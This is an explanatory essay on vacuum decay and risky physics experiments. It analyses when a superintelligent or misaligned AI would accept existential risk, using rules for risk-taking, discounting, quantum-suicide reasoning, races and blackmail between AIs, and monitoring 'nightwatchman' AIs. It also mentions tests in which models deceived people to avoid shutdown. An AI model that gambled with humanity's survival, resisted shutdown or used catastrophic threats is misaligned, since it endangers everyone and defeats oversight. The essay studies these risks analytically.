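Let g be the fraction by which a discovery would increase everything the AI can achieve, so g = 1 means doubling it. The size of g depends on how much known physics already allows.

Stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Matter that spirals into a large black hole releases 5.7 percent of its mass as light. A small black hole could convert a larger share, because Hawking radiation would turn whatever the hole swallowed into photons, neutrinos and other low-mass particles. Strumia calculates that a hole of 100 million tonnes would emit about 10¹¹ watts, consuming roughly a milligram of matter per second. Surrounding gas at about atmospheric density could replace the lost mass, but the balance would be unstable. The operators would also have to keep the hole in free fall, since electric forces are much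 too weak to hold it up.

New physics could help more with matter that is out of reach today. About 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. An AI that learned to use all of it would have about 50 times as much matter as one limited to the other 2 percent.

An AI might gain more computation by waiting than from any discovery in physics. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature. Space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. An AI that saved its energy until then could in principle do around 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. Ord warns that there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures, and other researchers have questioned the strategy. If it does work, the AI would have more than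 a trillion years to work on theory before it needed the results.

Getting closer to light speed than good engineering allows would gain little. A civilization that spreads at a fixed fraction of the speed of light can reach a volume proportional to the cube of that fraction. Going from 10 to 99 percent of light speed increases the volume almost a thousandfold, but going from 99 percent to the limit adds only 3 percent. Even light cannot cross the cosmic event horizon, now 16.5 billion light years away. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Faster-than-light travel could bring the rest of the observable universe within reach, but the known designs need negative energy and may destroy themselves.

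The most valuable new physics would offer a way to avoid the end of the universe. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe. It mentions one speculative escape: strong gravity might change the shape of space enough for life or information to pass into a baby universe. But Linde's work suggests that nobody could enter a universe made by inflation.

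| What new physics might provide | What known physics already allows | Largest gain (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at almost exactly the speed of light | Travel at 99 percent of it | 0.03 |
| Capture of the neutrinos from small black holes | Capture of the other radiation | 1, if neutrinos carry half the energy |
| Access to the whole observable universe | About 20 billion reachable galaxies | About 20 |
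| Use of dark matter and thin gas | Use of the other 2 percent of matter | 49 |
| Use of dark energy | Nothing | No known limit |
| Survival without end | A very long but finite future | No known limit |

### Energy from a vacuum bubble

The total amount of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, has no known limit because its density stays constant as space grows, but a cubic kilometre contains only about 0.6 joules of it. If dark energy is the energy of our vacuum, vacuum decay would be the most direct way to release it. Decay to a deeper Higgs vacuum, if one exists, would release far more energy from the same volume.

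Strumia asks whether somebody could open a small bubble of that vacuum, take energy from it and close it again. A nuclear reactor eventually runs out of fuel, but an expanding bubble meets new vacuum wherever it goes, so something would have to stop it. Because most particles would be much heavier inside the bubble, a beam of them aimed at the wall would push it inward. Intense beams or extremely hot gas on every side might therefore hold the bubble in place, but it would stay stable only while its operators kept the temperature right.

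The required pressure depends on the energy difference between the two vacuums, which is unknown. If the difference is near the Planck scale, nobody could control the bubble. If it is near the instability scale, the energy density is about 10³⁷ times that of nuclear fuel. A bubble 10⁻¹⁶ metres in radius could then release up to 10²⁸ joules, enough to supply humanity's present energy use for about 25 million years.

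The operators would have only about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds to act, the time light takes to cross that distance. After that, holding the bubble back while its gravity was still weak would take more energy than it had released. Because energy is conserved, closing the bubble would take at least as much energy as it had released, so the cycle would produce no net energy.

Strumia finds a possible gain only if the bubble grows until its own gravity is strong. The matter inside would then collapse into a black hole. More intense beams might close the bubble and leave behind the hole, which the operators could use to turn matter into energy. He acknowledges that control is "not established" and "involves dangerously fast time-scales". The gain is also limited, because a small black hole could produce at most about 17 times as much energy per tonne of fuel as a large one, and an AI might be able to make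 a small hole without opening a bubble.

### A rule for accepting the risk

Suppose an AI can achieve a total value of 1 without the experiment. The experiment destroys everything with probability p. If it doesn't, it has a probability q of making a discovery that raises the total to 1 + g. The expected value of running it is

(1 − p)(1 + qg).

An agent that maximizes expected value runs the experiment if this is more than 1, which means

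p < qg/(1 + qg).

When qg is small, the limit on p is very nearly q times g.

Suppose an experiment has a 10 percent chance of showing how to get 1 percent more out of every galaxy. Then qg is 0.001, and the AI should refuse if the risk is above about one in a thousand. If the risk is one in a million, it should go ahead. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, it would expect to lose the equivalent of 20,000 galaxies and gain the equivalent of 20 million. The one-in-a-thousand limit is a trillion times Kent's looser standard of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, so even a modest gain could lead such an AI to accept a risk that most people would find outrageous.

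The resources needed to build and run the machine would hardly affect the decision. A thousand Planck-scale proton collisions would take the mass-energy of about 70,000 Suns, while the stars within reach have a combined mass of at least 5 × 10²⁰ Suns.

Now suppose the experiment has only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but success would multiply everything the AI can achieve by a trillion. Then qg is about 1,000, and the rule allows a 99.9 percent chance of destroying everything. If the chance of success is a million times smaller, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. No evidence could distinguish between two chances this small, so the decision would depend on guesses about both q and p.

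This calculation assumes that the AI could never make the discovery safely. If it has a probability s of doing so without the experiment, refusing is worth 1 + sg. For a very large g, the rule becomes approximately

p < 1 − s/q.

If safer research is 90 percent as likely to succeed as the experiment, the AI should accept a risk of at most 10 percent, and it should accept none if the two are equally likely to succeed. A huge possible gain also makes survival more valuable, because a surviving AI can keep looking for new physics. Some goals would lead to a different rule, such as goals that limit how much value the AI can gain.

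### The price of waiting

An AI could reduce the risk by working on theory for longer, but while it waited, the accelerating expansion of the universe would carry about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or one part in 5,000 over a million years.

If the AI postponed everything for a million years, it would therefore lose about 0.02 percent of what it could achieve. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points, for example from 0.1 percent to 0.07 percent. *An animated introduction to longtermism feat Robert Miles* cites an estimate by Bostrom that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of faster development. On Ord's figures, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

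But an AI could send out ships at once and delay only the experiment. It would lose only part of the possible gain from the discovery, because the news would reach fewer galaxies. The table shows the longest delay that would be worthwhile if the delay removed the risk completely. The last column uses the earlier example in which qg is 0.001.

| Risk of the experiment | Longest delay if everything waits | Longest delay if only the experiment waits |
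|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 years | 500 million years |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 years | 5 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 days | 5 years |

So when the possible gain is modest, an AI should be willing to spend a very long time on theory to remove even a small risk. It would also have less reason to hurry than people do now, since, as Bostrom points out, a superintelligence without rivals would not face an arms race. These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it does not, the AI might lose even less by waiting.

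The AI could not get the benefits of an experiment without the danger by running it far away. News of a discovery would travel at the speed of light and a vacuum bubble at almost the same speed, so nearly every galaxy that could benefit from the experiment would also be in danger from it. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut each group of galaxies off from all the others, and an experiment could then help or destroy only the group where it was run.

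### Using the knowledge to prevent a decay

An AI that never intended to trigger vacuum decay would still want to know whether anyone else could. If its civilization had spread to 20 billion galaxies, and each galaxy had a one-in-a-billion chance per million years of someone triggering a decay, the AI should expect about 20 decays every million years.

The physics determines what the AI would have to prevent. If vacuum decay requires a coordinated wave of a thousand Higgs bosons, the AI could watch for accelerators longer than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. If small black holes can trigger decay, the AI would have to control every machine that could make one. If the vacuum is stable, the AI would not need to do anything.

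An AI could get some of this knowledge without a dangerous experiment, for example by measuring the top quark more precisely. Strumia adds that collisions of a few particles at very high energies could reveal how deep the other vacuum is without creating a bubble. But his argument that such collisions are safe might not hold for an unknown, strongly interacting field, so an AI that wanted to test for one in order to prevent vacuum decay might have to risk causing it.

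Knowing how to trigger a decay would itself also be dangerous, because a rebel could use the instructions for preventing one to work out how to cause it. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence unsure it would stay in control might choose not to develop technologies that would make losing control more destructive. It could safely publish a proof that nobody can trigger vacuum decay, but it would have strong reasons to keep a working method secret or to stop its research before finding one.

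## Whether shared destruction would make a misaligned AI cautious

An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would have little reason to destroy them. This suggests a reassuring argument about misaligned AIs, those whose goals conflict with what their makers intended:

1. Vacuum decay would destroy the AI and everything it values.
2. An AI with lasting goals wants to keep existing so that it can pursue them.
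3. A superintelligence would notice if an experiment might trigger vacuum decay.
4. Even an AI hostile to humanity would therefore avoid the experiment.

An AI could survive releasing an engineered virus but not vacuum decay at close range, so its interest in avoiding vacuum decay overlaps with ours. However, each premise of this argument is false for some possible AIs, and even an AI for which they all hold may accept a risk that people would refuse.

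### How much the AI would lose

A strangelet or a small black hole that consumed the Earth would not harm an AI with copies of itself around other stars. An AI that did not care about people might therefore readily accept those risks. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, warns that strange matter might spread through a whole galaxy, but he thinks an extremely advanced civilization could probably contain it.

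Vacuum decay might not destroy everything the AI had built either. An appendix to *Destroying the universe* works out which settled galaxies a bubble could reach. Even a bubble released today could not pass the cosmic event horizon, 16.5 billion light years away, and one released later could not get as far. An AI's ships travelling at a steady 99 percent of the speed of light could eventually cover 99 percent of that distance, so a bubble released at home 165 million years after they left would never catch the leading ones. If the AI waited a billion years to release the bubble, about 14 percent of the volume its ships could ever reach would escape. An AI that had only just begun to expand would still lose practically everything.

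### AIs with little stake in the future

An AI that values each year 10 percent less than the year before values its whole future at only ten times the present year. This discounting makes it very impatient, but does not make it accept a larger risk for an immediate gain, because it shrinks later gains along with later losses. In the earlier example of an experiment with a 10 percent chance of getting 1 percent more out of every galaxy, a patient AI would wait up to 500 million years to remove a one-in-10,000 risk. The impatient AI would wait at most one year, or about three and a half days if the risk were one in a million.

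This AI would even accept certain destruction if it came late enough. Suppose small black holes do trigger vacuum decay as they finish evaporating, and the AI could run a power station on one that will evaporate in 100 years. It would lose only one part in 38,000 of what it values to destruction a century from now, so it would build the power station for a gain of 0.003 percent in the meantime.

An AI whose goal ends with a short task has no stake in what happens afterwards. For example, such an AI might have to deliver a measurement by Friday. A safe method has a 99 percent chance of working, and a dangerous experiment has a 99.5 percent chance if it does not destroy everything first. The AI would choose the dangerous experiment unless the risk of destruction was above about one in 200. Very few short tasks need a giant accelerator, so most such AIs would never consider one. But if someone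 assigned the experiment as the task, the AI would have no reason of its own to refuse.

Shared destruction could deter an AI that does not care about its own survival, as long as its goal requires the world to continue. An AI that wants paperclips and does not mind being switched off would still refuse to trigger vacuum decay, because the paperclips would not survive. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models disobeyed or deceived people to avoid being shut down, but they did so inconsistently and mostly in staged situations, so the results do not tell us what a superintelligence would want.

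An AI's indifference to being shut down could be dangerous if designers produced it carelessly. To keep the AI from resisting being switched off, they might make it ignore every outcome in which it stops running. It would then also ignore outcomes in which vacuum decay destroyed it, so it would run any experiment that offered a gain, however likely the experiment was to trigger vacuum decay.

### Counting only the surviving branches

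A belief about quantum mechanics could have the same effect. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If an experiment has a 90 percent chance of causing vacuum decay, the decay still does not happen in some branches. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a dispute among supporters of this interpretation. Some, including the physicist Max Tegmark, believe a person in such a situation should always expect to survive. Others, including Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, think the danger is the same as in a single world governed by chance.

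An AI that took the first view and cared only about what it would experience would run the experiment at any risk below 100 percent. It might even cause decays on purpose to solve problems. For example, it could use a quantum random number generator to guess a password at trillion-to-one odds, and trigger a decay whenever the guess was wrong. It would then have the password in every branch where it survived.

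One participant in an online discussion, *False vacuum the universe playing quantum suicide*, replies that quantum suicide doesn't require a false vacuum. Ordinary radioactive decay would do, as in Erwin Schrödinger's cat thought experiment. An AI that relied on quantum suicide reasoning would probably also be careless about everyday dangers to itself, and people might notice that long before it could build a collider.

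The exception depends on what the AI values, not on whether the many-worlds interpretation is true. An AI that wanted paperclips in as many branches as possible would count each destroyed branch as a loss, so it would be as cautious as one that believed in a single world.

### An AI that is nearly satisfied

Some goals have a maximum value. Suppose an AI can never value any outcome at more than 1, and expects to stay at 0.999 if it does nothing. Even a perfect discovery could add only 0.001, so with a 10 percent chance of success it should accept a risk of destruction of at most about one in 10,000. If it expects to stay at 0.999999, the limit is about one in 10 million. This AI would refuse most dangerous experiments, so it is the best case for the argument that shared destruction would make a misaligned AI cautious.

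The threat of shared destruction would make a misaligned AI cautious only if its goals required the world to continue. An AI that only wanted to have proved a certain theorem would lose nothing in a vacuum decay once it had the proof. If it had any doubt about the proof that a dangerous experiment could reduce, it would have a reason to run the experiment.

Even an AI with no such limit may become more cautious if extra resources help it less and less. In the short story *An AGI's repugnant physics experiment*, an AI spends everything in the universe on a slim chance of expanding beyond it. A comment on the story cites a talk by Anna Salamon, who argued that an AI trying to improve its physics would be somewhat averse to risk if its progress grew more slowly than its share of the universe. If a quarter of the universe allowed half as much progress as the whole, for example, the AI would prefer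 a guaranteed quarter to a 40 percent chance of getting everything.

### An AI that wants to end suffering

All these AIs would treat vacuum decay as a loss or ignore it, but an AI that valued ending suffering above everything else might want it. Negative utilitarianism is the moral theory that our only duty is to minimize suffering. Ingemar Hedenius in 1955 and R. N. Smart in 1958 objected that such a theory would require someone to kill everyone if they could (Knutsson 2019, *The world destruction argument*).

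An AI that wanted to end suffering would run the experiment hoping it would go wrong. Coleman and De Luccia found that the inside of a vacuum-decay bubble collapses almost at once. The AI would count this in the plan's favour, because nothing inside could suffer. The bubble would also reach everywhere the AI's ships could, and sooner. Stone thinks a wish to end suffering across a galaxy is the most likely reason for anyone to set off a catastrophe on this scale. He adds that an AI with no interest in preserving itself could do it by vacuum decay, against which there is no defence.

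Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, has similar implications. It would approve of killing everyone if happier beings took their place, or if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. A vacuum bubble leaves no room for replacements, so only the second case could justify vacuum decay. An AI could cite some evidence for that case. Knutsson reports that Sara Shields, an expert on animal welfare, rated the lives of farm animals in the United States on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave −7 to both caged hens and fish. But an AI powerful enough to trigger a decay could probably improve these lives instead. An ordinary utilitarian would prefer that, but a negative utilitarian would not unless the AI could remove all suffering.

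Utilitarians often answer such objections by saying that killing is unlikely to be the best choice in real life. That is a good answer for humans, whose attempts would probably fail and cause more suffering, but a weaker one for a superintelligence that expects to succeed.

An AI that wanted vacuum decay would search for a way to cause it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that dangerous weapons usually come from directed search rather than chance. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that turns any water it touches into more of itself. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules have occurred in the Earth's history, but somebody who understood water well enough could look for the dangerous ones. Similarly, the fact that natural collisions have been harmless is little reassurance against an AI looking for something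 that has never occurred in nature.

### When a cautious AI is wrong

An agent can want to avoid a disaster without knowing how. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how people could be careful about every danger they knew of and still destroy their world.

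An AI could make a similar mistake about the vacuum. Suppose two theories fit all its data equally well, and only the more complicated one includes a lower-energy vacuum. If the AI relies entirely on the simpler theory, it will see no danger. The wish to survive gives an AI a reason to allow for the chance that its preferred theory is wrong, but it cannot make the AI think of a theory it has missed.

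### A gamble that people would refuse

An AI may also judge the risk correctly and accept it, even though people would not. For the same small chance of getting more out of every galaxy, the AI would accept a risk of up to about one in 1,000. With more than eight billion people alive, a risk that size means over eight million expected deaths.

People who mainly want to live out their lives gain nothing from more productive galaxies, so they should accept no risk for them. But the discovery might also improve life on Earth, for instance through better medicine. If people have 40 years left on average and care only about how long they live, then with a 10 percent chance of success, the highest risk they should accept depends on how many years the discovery would add to their lives.

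| Extra life for each person if the experiment succeeds | Highest risk people should accept | Highest risk the AI should accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 day | 1 in 146,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 146 days | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 40 years | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, people should accept more risk than the AI. They would also be less willing to wait, because they would die long before the AI had finished a few thousand years of theory. But many people care about their children and humanity's future, which would lower the risk they accept to extend their own lives.

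The difference grows if the AI runs many experiments. Suppose each has a risk of nine in 10,000, just under the AI's limit, and the AI runs 1,000 of them. The AI's expected achievement rises by 10 percent, but the chance that everyone dies is 59 percent. For the AI, greater achievements in the futures where it survives outweigh the loss of the others, but people who only want to live out their lives gain nothing from those achievements.

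### A race between AIs

Rivalry can make even a cautious AI take large risks. Suppose two AIs will each get half of the resources if neither runs a certain experiment. If only one runs it, that AI gets 90 percent. If both run it, each still gets half. Each run has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything. The table shows the first AI's expected share of the resources.

| | Second AI waits | Second AI experiments |
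|---|---|---|
| First AI waits | 50% | 9% |
| First AI experiments | 81% | 40.5% |

Each AI does better by experimenting, whatever the other does. If both experiment, there is a 19 percent chance that everything is destroyed, and each expects to end up with less than if both had waited. With these shares, experimenting remains the better choice for each AI until the risk from each experiment reaches 44 percent. Both AIs care about avoiding destruction, but each considers resources its rival controls almost as bad as resources that no longer exist, so the race would be less dangerous if their goals overlapped.

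A dangerous mistake becomes more likely as the number of rival AIs grows. If five AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of badly underestimating a risk, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does.

The AIs could agree to wait and divide the resources, but each would need a way to check on the other. An accelerator longer than the distance to the Moon would be hard to hide, although a smaller machine might not be. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that punishment could not enforce such agreements across a galaxy or between galaxies. News of a violation might take millions of years to arrive, and after a vacuum decay there would be nobody left to punish.

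Forethought proposes instead that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a "nightwatchman", an AI with more power than anyone else in the colony the probe founds. The nightwatchman would monitor large industrial projects, stop forbidden experiments, and prevent any ship from leaving without a copy of itself. If all the nightwatchmen had the same design, one flaw could affect every colony. Different designs would avoid that but increase the chance that at least one was faulty, and one failure could be enough to allow vacuum decay. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a few narrow rules.

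### Vacuum decay as blackmail

An AI that was losing such a race could threaten to trigger vacuum decay unless its rival gave it a share of the resources. Even if the rival thought there was only a 1 percent chance that refusing would lead to decay, it would be better off giving up anything less than 1 percent of what it had. For an AI with 20 billion galaxies, that is up to 200 million galaxies.

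There are good reasons to doubt the threat. The AI might not be able to carry it out, and just over half of the physicists surveyed by Stone and colleagues thought nobody could do so reliably. The AI could not prove its ability with a test, as a country can with a nuclear bomb, because a successful test would cause the disaster. It could explain its method, but the rival would then have the method too.

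The AI might also be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would destroy everything it wanted. It could make the threat more believable by building a machine that triggers the decay automatically unless others meet its demands. An AI with little to lose would be more believable even without the machine. If it expected to get 1 percent of the resources without a threat and 20 percent if the threat succeeded, it should be willing to accept up to a 95 percent risk of destruction. A very impatient AI might even gain from a decay that would take a long time to reach all the disputed space, because its patient rivals would have less reason to fight over territory that was going to be destroyed.

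A rival could try to discourage threats by making it known that it never gives in. A blackmailer who believed this would have nothing to gain from a threat. The policy would fail if the blackmailer did not believe it, or if, before hearing of it, the blackmailer had built a machine to carry out the threat automatically.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a way to limit the damage from threats. Alice, who fears blackmail, changes her goals so that she also strongly dislikes something harmless, such as the existence of a particular sphere. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening what she originally cared about. If he carries out the threat, he does little real harm. The method does not stop extortion, because Alice may still hand over resources.

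Bob would have a strong reason to threaten to make the sphere rather than cause vacuum decay, because making a sphere would not destroy him and Alice would find the threat easier to believe. But these advantages could make blackmail more common. A surrogate goal would also not stop an AI that wanted vacuum decay for its own sake, because such an AI would not need to make threats.

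## Vacuum decay as an explanation of the silent sky

Many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so other civilizations may already have faced these choices. Nobody has found any sign of them. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos "Where are they?", and astronomers now call the puzzle the Fermi paradox. Lacki estimates that a civilization able to reach the nearest stars could spread through the whole galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, less than one percent of the galaxy's age. In 1998 Robin Hanson called whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It could be an early step that life rarely gets past, or a later disaster that almost always happens, in which case it may still lie ahead of us.

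A fatal physics experiment is one candidate for a late filter. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions from Bostrom that a dangerous technology must meet: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations discover it, and the discovery almost always leads to disaster. These conditions are hard to meet. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that the paradox would be almost as strong even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, because the rest could still be widespread. Natural disasters have the same difficulty. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that gamma-ray bursts may be the closest known thing to a Great Filter, but doubts that they are lethal enough.

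### Accidents that destroy one planet

A strangelet that consumed its makers' planet would silence one civilization and leave its neighbours unharmed. Such an accident could act as a filter only if it happened before the civilization settled other stars. An accident at a machine like RHIC or the LHC would be early enough, but humans have run both for years, so such accidents cannot end nearly every civilization unless we are a very rare exception. Civilizations would probably build larger machines only after that stage. Stone notes that most disasters that could destroy a whole solar system need technology far beyond what interstellar travel requires, so a civilization would usually have spread before it could cause one.

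Local disasters also leave remains. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) argues that looking for dead civilizations may be our best chance of finding evidence of intelligent life beyond the Earth. A planet turned into strange matter would be hard to recognize, though. It would be too small to block its star's light, but most ordinary planets do not block their star's light either, because their orbits do not pass between the star and the Earth.

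### Why vacuum decay cannot hide a civilization

Vacuum decay works differently because the bubble arrives at almost the same moment as the light from its formation. Suppose a civilization 1,000 light years away triggered a decay 900 years ago. We would now see it as it was 1,000 years ago, with its transmitters and machines running, and we would go on seeing it for another 100 years, until the bubble reached us. We would never see that the civilization had disappeared. Vacuum decay therefore cannot explain why we fail to see a particular civilization, because we can only see the civilization as it was before the decay.

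Vacuum decay could still explain the silence indirectly. If civilizations nearly always trigger a decay soon after they become noticeable, anyone still alive must be in a region that no resulting bubble has reached yet. Every observer would then see an empty sky, even in a universe with many civilizations.

A simple model shows how much of the silence vacuum decay could explain. Let n be the average number of advanced civilizations that arise in a past light cone like ours, and q the chance that any one of them triggers a decay early enough for the bubble to have reached us. Assume that civilizations that trigger such a decay are noticeable only briefly before they do so, and that we would notice all the others. If civilizations arise independently, the chance that no bubble has reached us is exp(−nq), and the chance that we see nobody is exp(−n(1 − q)). The table gives the results when n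 is 10.

| Chance that a civilization triggers a decay (q) | Chance that no bubble has reached us | Chance that survivors see nobody | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 8,100 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |

All observers find that no bubble has reached them, whatever q is, so the absence of bubbles is weak evidence that civilizations do not cause them. What we can infer from the silence depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence, which is unsettled. If it does not, only the third column matters, and an empty sky favours a high q. If it does, the last column matters, and because it equals exp(−n) for every q, the silence suggests that civilizations are rare but is not evidence about whether they trigger vacuum decay.

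Rarity is also the simpler explanation. For vacuum decay to explain the silence, it would have to be possible and easy enough for nearly every civilization to trigger, and nearly every one would have to have triggered it, deliberately or by accident. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that, given how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. It concludes that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival.

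### Whether survivors should expect to be early

If civilizations do trigger vacuum decay, most observers should find themselves early in cosmic history, when bubbles have reached fewer places. Suppose that, on average, one bubble would have reached a typical place by now, and ten would have by the time the universe is twice its present age. About 37 percent of places would be intact today but only one in 22,000 would be intact then, so observers would be about 8,000 times rarer for the same number of suitable planets.

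The Earth's formation date is inconclusive evidence. The Earth formed late enough to count against very frequent vacuum decays in the past, but early enough in the whole history of planet formation to hint that something usually ends the process. Vacuum decay could be the reason, but the early date could also be explained by civilizations settling young planets before life could evolve there, or by a lack of life around the small stars that will shine the longest.

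### Searches for alien accelerators

Astronomers can look for Planck-energy colliders themselves. Such a collider would waste nearly all its power on ordinary collisions, and Lacki argues that the neutrinos from these would be the best way to detect it. Most other particles would lose their energy on the way, but neutrinos can cross the observable universe with less than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting anything. When a very energetic neutrino strikes the Moon, it produces a shower of particles and a radio pulse that telescopes on Earth can detect.

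The NuMoon project watched the Moon for 46.7 hours with the Westerbork radio telescope in the Netherlands and found no such pulse. Lacki calculates that it would have detected a steady source at the centre of our galaxy emitting more than about 100,000 times the Sun's power in neutrinos of 10¹⁷ GeV. It could have missed a source as powerful as a whole galaxy (10 billion Suns) only 6.5 million light years away.

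The combined output of all such sources gives a better limit. Lacki infers from the absence of a neutrino background that steady galaxy-powered sources must be more than about 300 million light years apart on average, for neutrino energies up to 3 × 10¹⁵ GeV. At higher energies he relies on gamma rays, because about seven in every 10,000 of these neutrinos should hit the microwave background on their way here, and about half their energy would end up as gamma rays. The faintness of the observed gamma-ray glow implies that the sources are at least 100 million light years apart, so fewer than one percent of massive galaxies have such a source.

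Lacki concludes that no Planck accelerator is running in our galaxy, but his limit does not rule out every design. Photon and neutrino colliders could produce a Planck-scale event in a million years with less power than NuMoon could have detected. The limits also assume that the machines run steadily and send neutrinos in all directions. If every large galaxy had fired a proton collider in one short burst during the past 10 billion years, there would be about one burst a year in the observable universe. The chance of one occurring during NuMoon's 46.7 hours of observation would be about 0.5 percent.

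Newer work has not much changed the limits at the highest energies. Troitsky (2026), in *Combined constraints on the diffuse flux of cosmic neutrinos*, combined searches with detectors in ice and water, air-shower arrays, balloons and radio telescopes. Using Lacki's formula, the strongest limit, at about 3 × 10⁷ GeV, implies that steady galaxy-powered sources of such neutrinos are roughly a billion light years apart or more. At the top of the range, 10¹⁷ GeV, or 1/120 of the Planck energy, the limits still depend on the older observations of the Moon. Lacki expected the LOFAR radio telescope to improve the limits by a factor of 10 to 100, but according to *Neutrino Astronomy at High Energies* (2026), LOFAR has not yet published any neutrino results. The balloon experiment PUEO flew over Antarctica between December 2025 and January 2026 but has not yet published a limit.

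Signs that an alien, galaxy-powered proton collider had run for millions of years would be good news. At one Planck-scale event every 100,000 years, dozens of such collisions would have left the vacuum intact. A collider that had only just started would offer no such reassurance. Its neutrinos could reach us long before its first Planck-scale event, so we might see it even if that event always destroyed everything. The lack of any steady, bright source therefore suggests that few civilizations are now working toward a Planck-scale collision with proton beams, whatever its result would be.

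Lacki also considered other kinds of large-scale engineering. If one galaxy in a thousand contained a civilization that used a galaxy's worth of power and emitted 1 percent of it as radio waves, gamma rays or high-energy neutrinos, the sky would be brighter in that kind of radiation than it is.

### Many independent actors

If we are alone, the danger would come from our own descendants. Suppose there are N independent groups that could each trigger a decay, and each has a probability p of doing so in some period. The chance that at least one does is

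1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a billion, the total risk is 0.1 percent for a million groups, 63 percent for a billion, and 99.995 percent for 10 billion.

The risk also accumulates over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* applies the same reasoning to engineered diseases. If a million people in each civilization could cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all civilizations would be gone after about 700 years. After 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ would be left, or about one survivor if every star in the visible universe had started with a civilization. A technology can therefore be a nearly perfect filter even if almost nobody misuses it, as long as enough people have access to it for long enough.

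Stone makes this argument about a settled galaxy and concludes that, with so many star systems developing independently for billions of years, somebody will almost certainly start a disaster that destroys the whole civilization. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over a billion years, 100 million star systems would each need an annual risk below 10⁻¹⁹.

The formula proves less than Stone claims, because it assumes that p is above zero, that the groups are independent and that p does not fall towards zero over time. If vacuum decay is impossible to trigger, p is zero for everyone. On the 25 percent estimate in *Destroying the universe*, even an unlimited number of attempts would give a total risk of 25 percent. The groups might not be independent, because settlers might share safeguards that work everywhere or fail everywhere. A risk that falls quickly enough never adds up to certainty.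 If a civilization's total risk started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every century, the chance of disaster over all future time would be 13 percent.

### Outrunning the bubbles

The expansion of the universe limits how far a bubble can travel, so some settled galaxies could survive. *Destroying the universe* models how many. It uses coordinates that expand with the universe, so that galaxies stay in place, and its unit of distance is the farthest that light leaving home today can ever reach.

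Suppose settlers spread at the speed of light and some galaxies trigger a decay as soon as settlers arrive. A bubble that starts at distance s from home has a distance of 1 − s left to travel. It will therefore eventually destroy a given galaxy if s plus the distance from the bubble's starting point to that galaxy is less than 1. For a galaxy at distance r from home, all the dangerous starting points lie inside an ellipsoid, which fills a fraction (1 − r²)/8 of the reachable volume. If N is the expected number of triggers in the whole volume, the galaxy's chance of surviving is

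exp(−N(1 − r²)/8).

Galaxies near home are the least likely to survive. At the frontier, r is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because a bubble that starts behind the settlers moves no faster than they do. When N is large, on average about 12/N of all settled galaxies survive. If each galaxy has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering decay, about 12 million galaxies survive, however many more were settled.

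The result is very different if settlers travel more slowly than the bubbles. The last column applies the same model to ships traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light.

| Expected number of triggers | Galaxies that survive, settlement at light speed | Galaxies that survive, settlement at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 11% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | About 5 in a billion |

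In the slower case, bubbles from many galaxies can reach even the frontier, so the chance of survival falls exponentially as triggers become more common.

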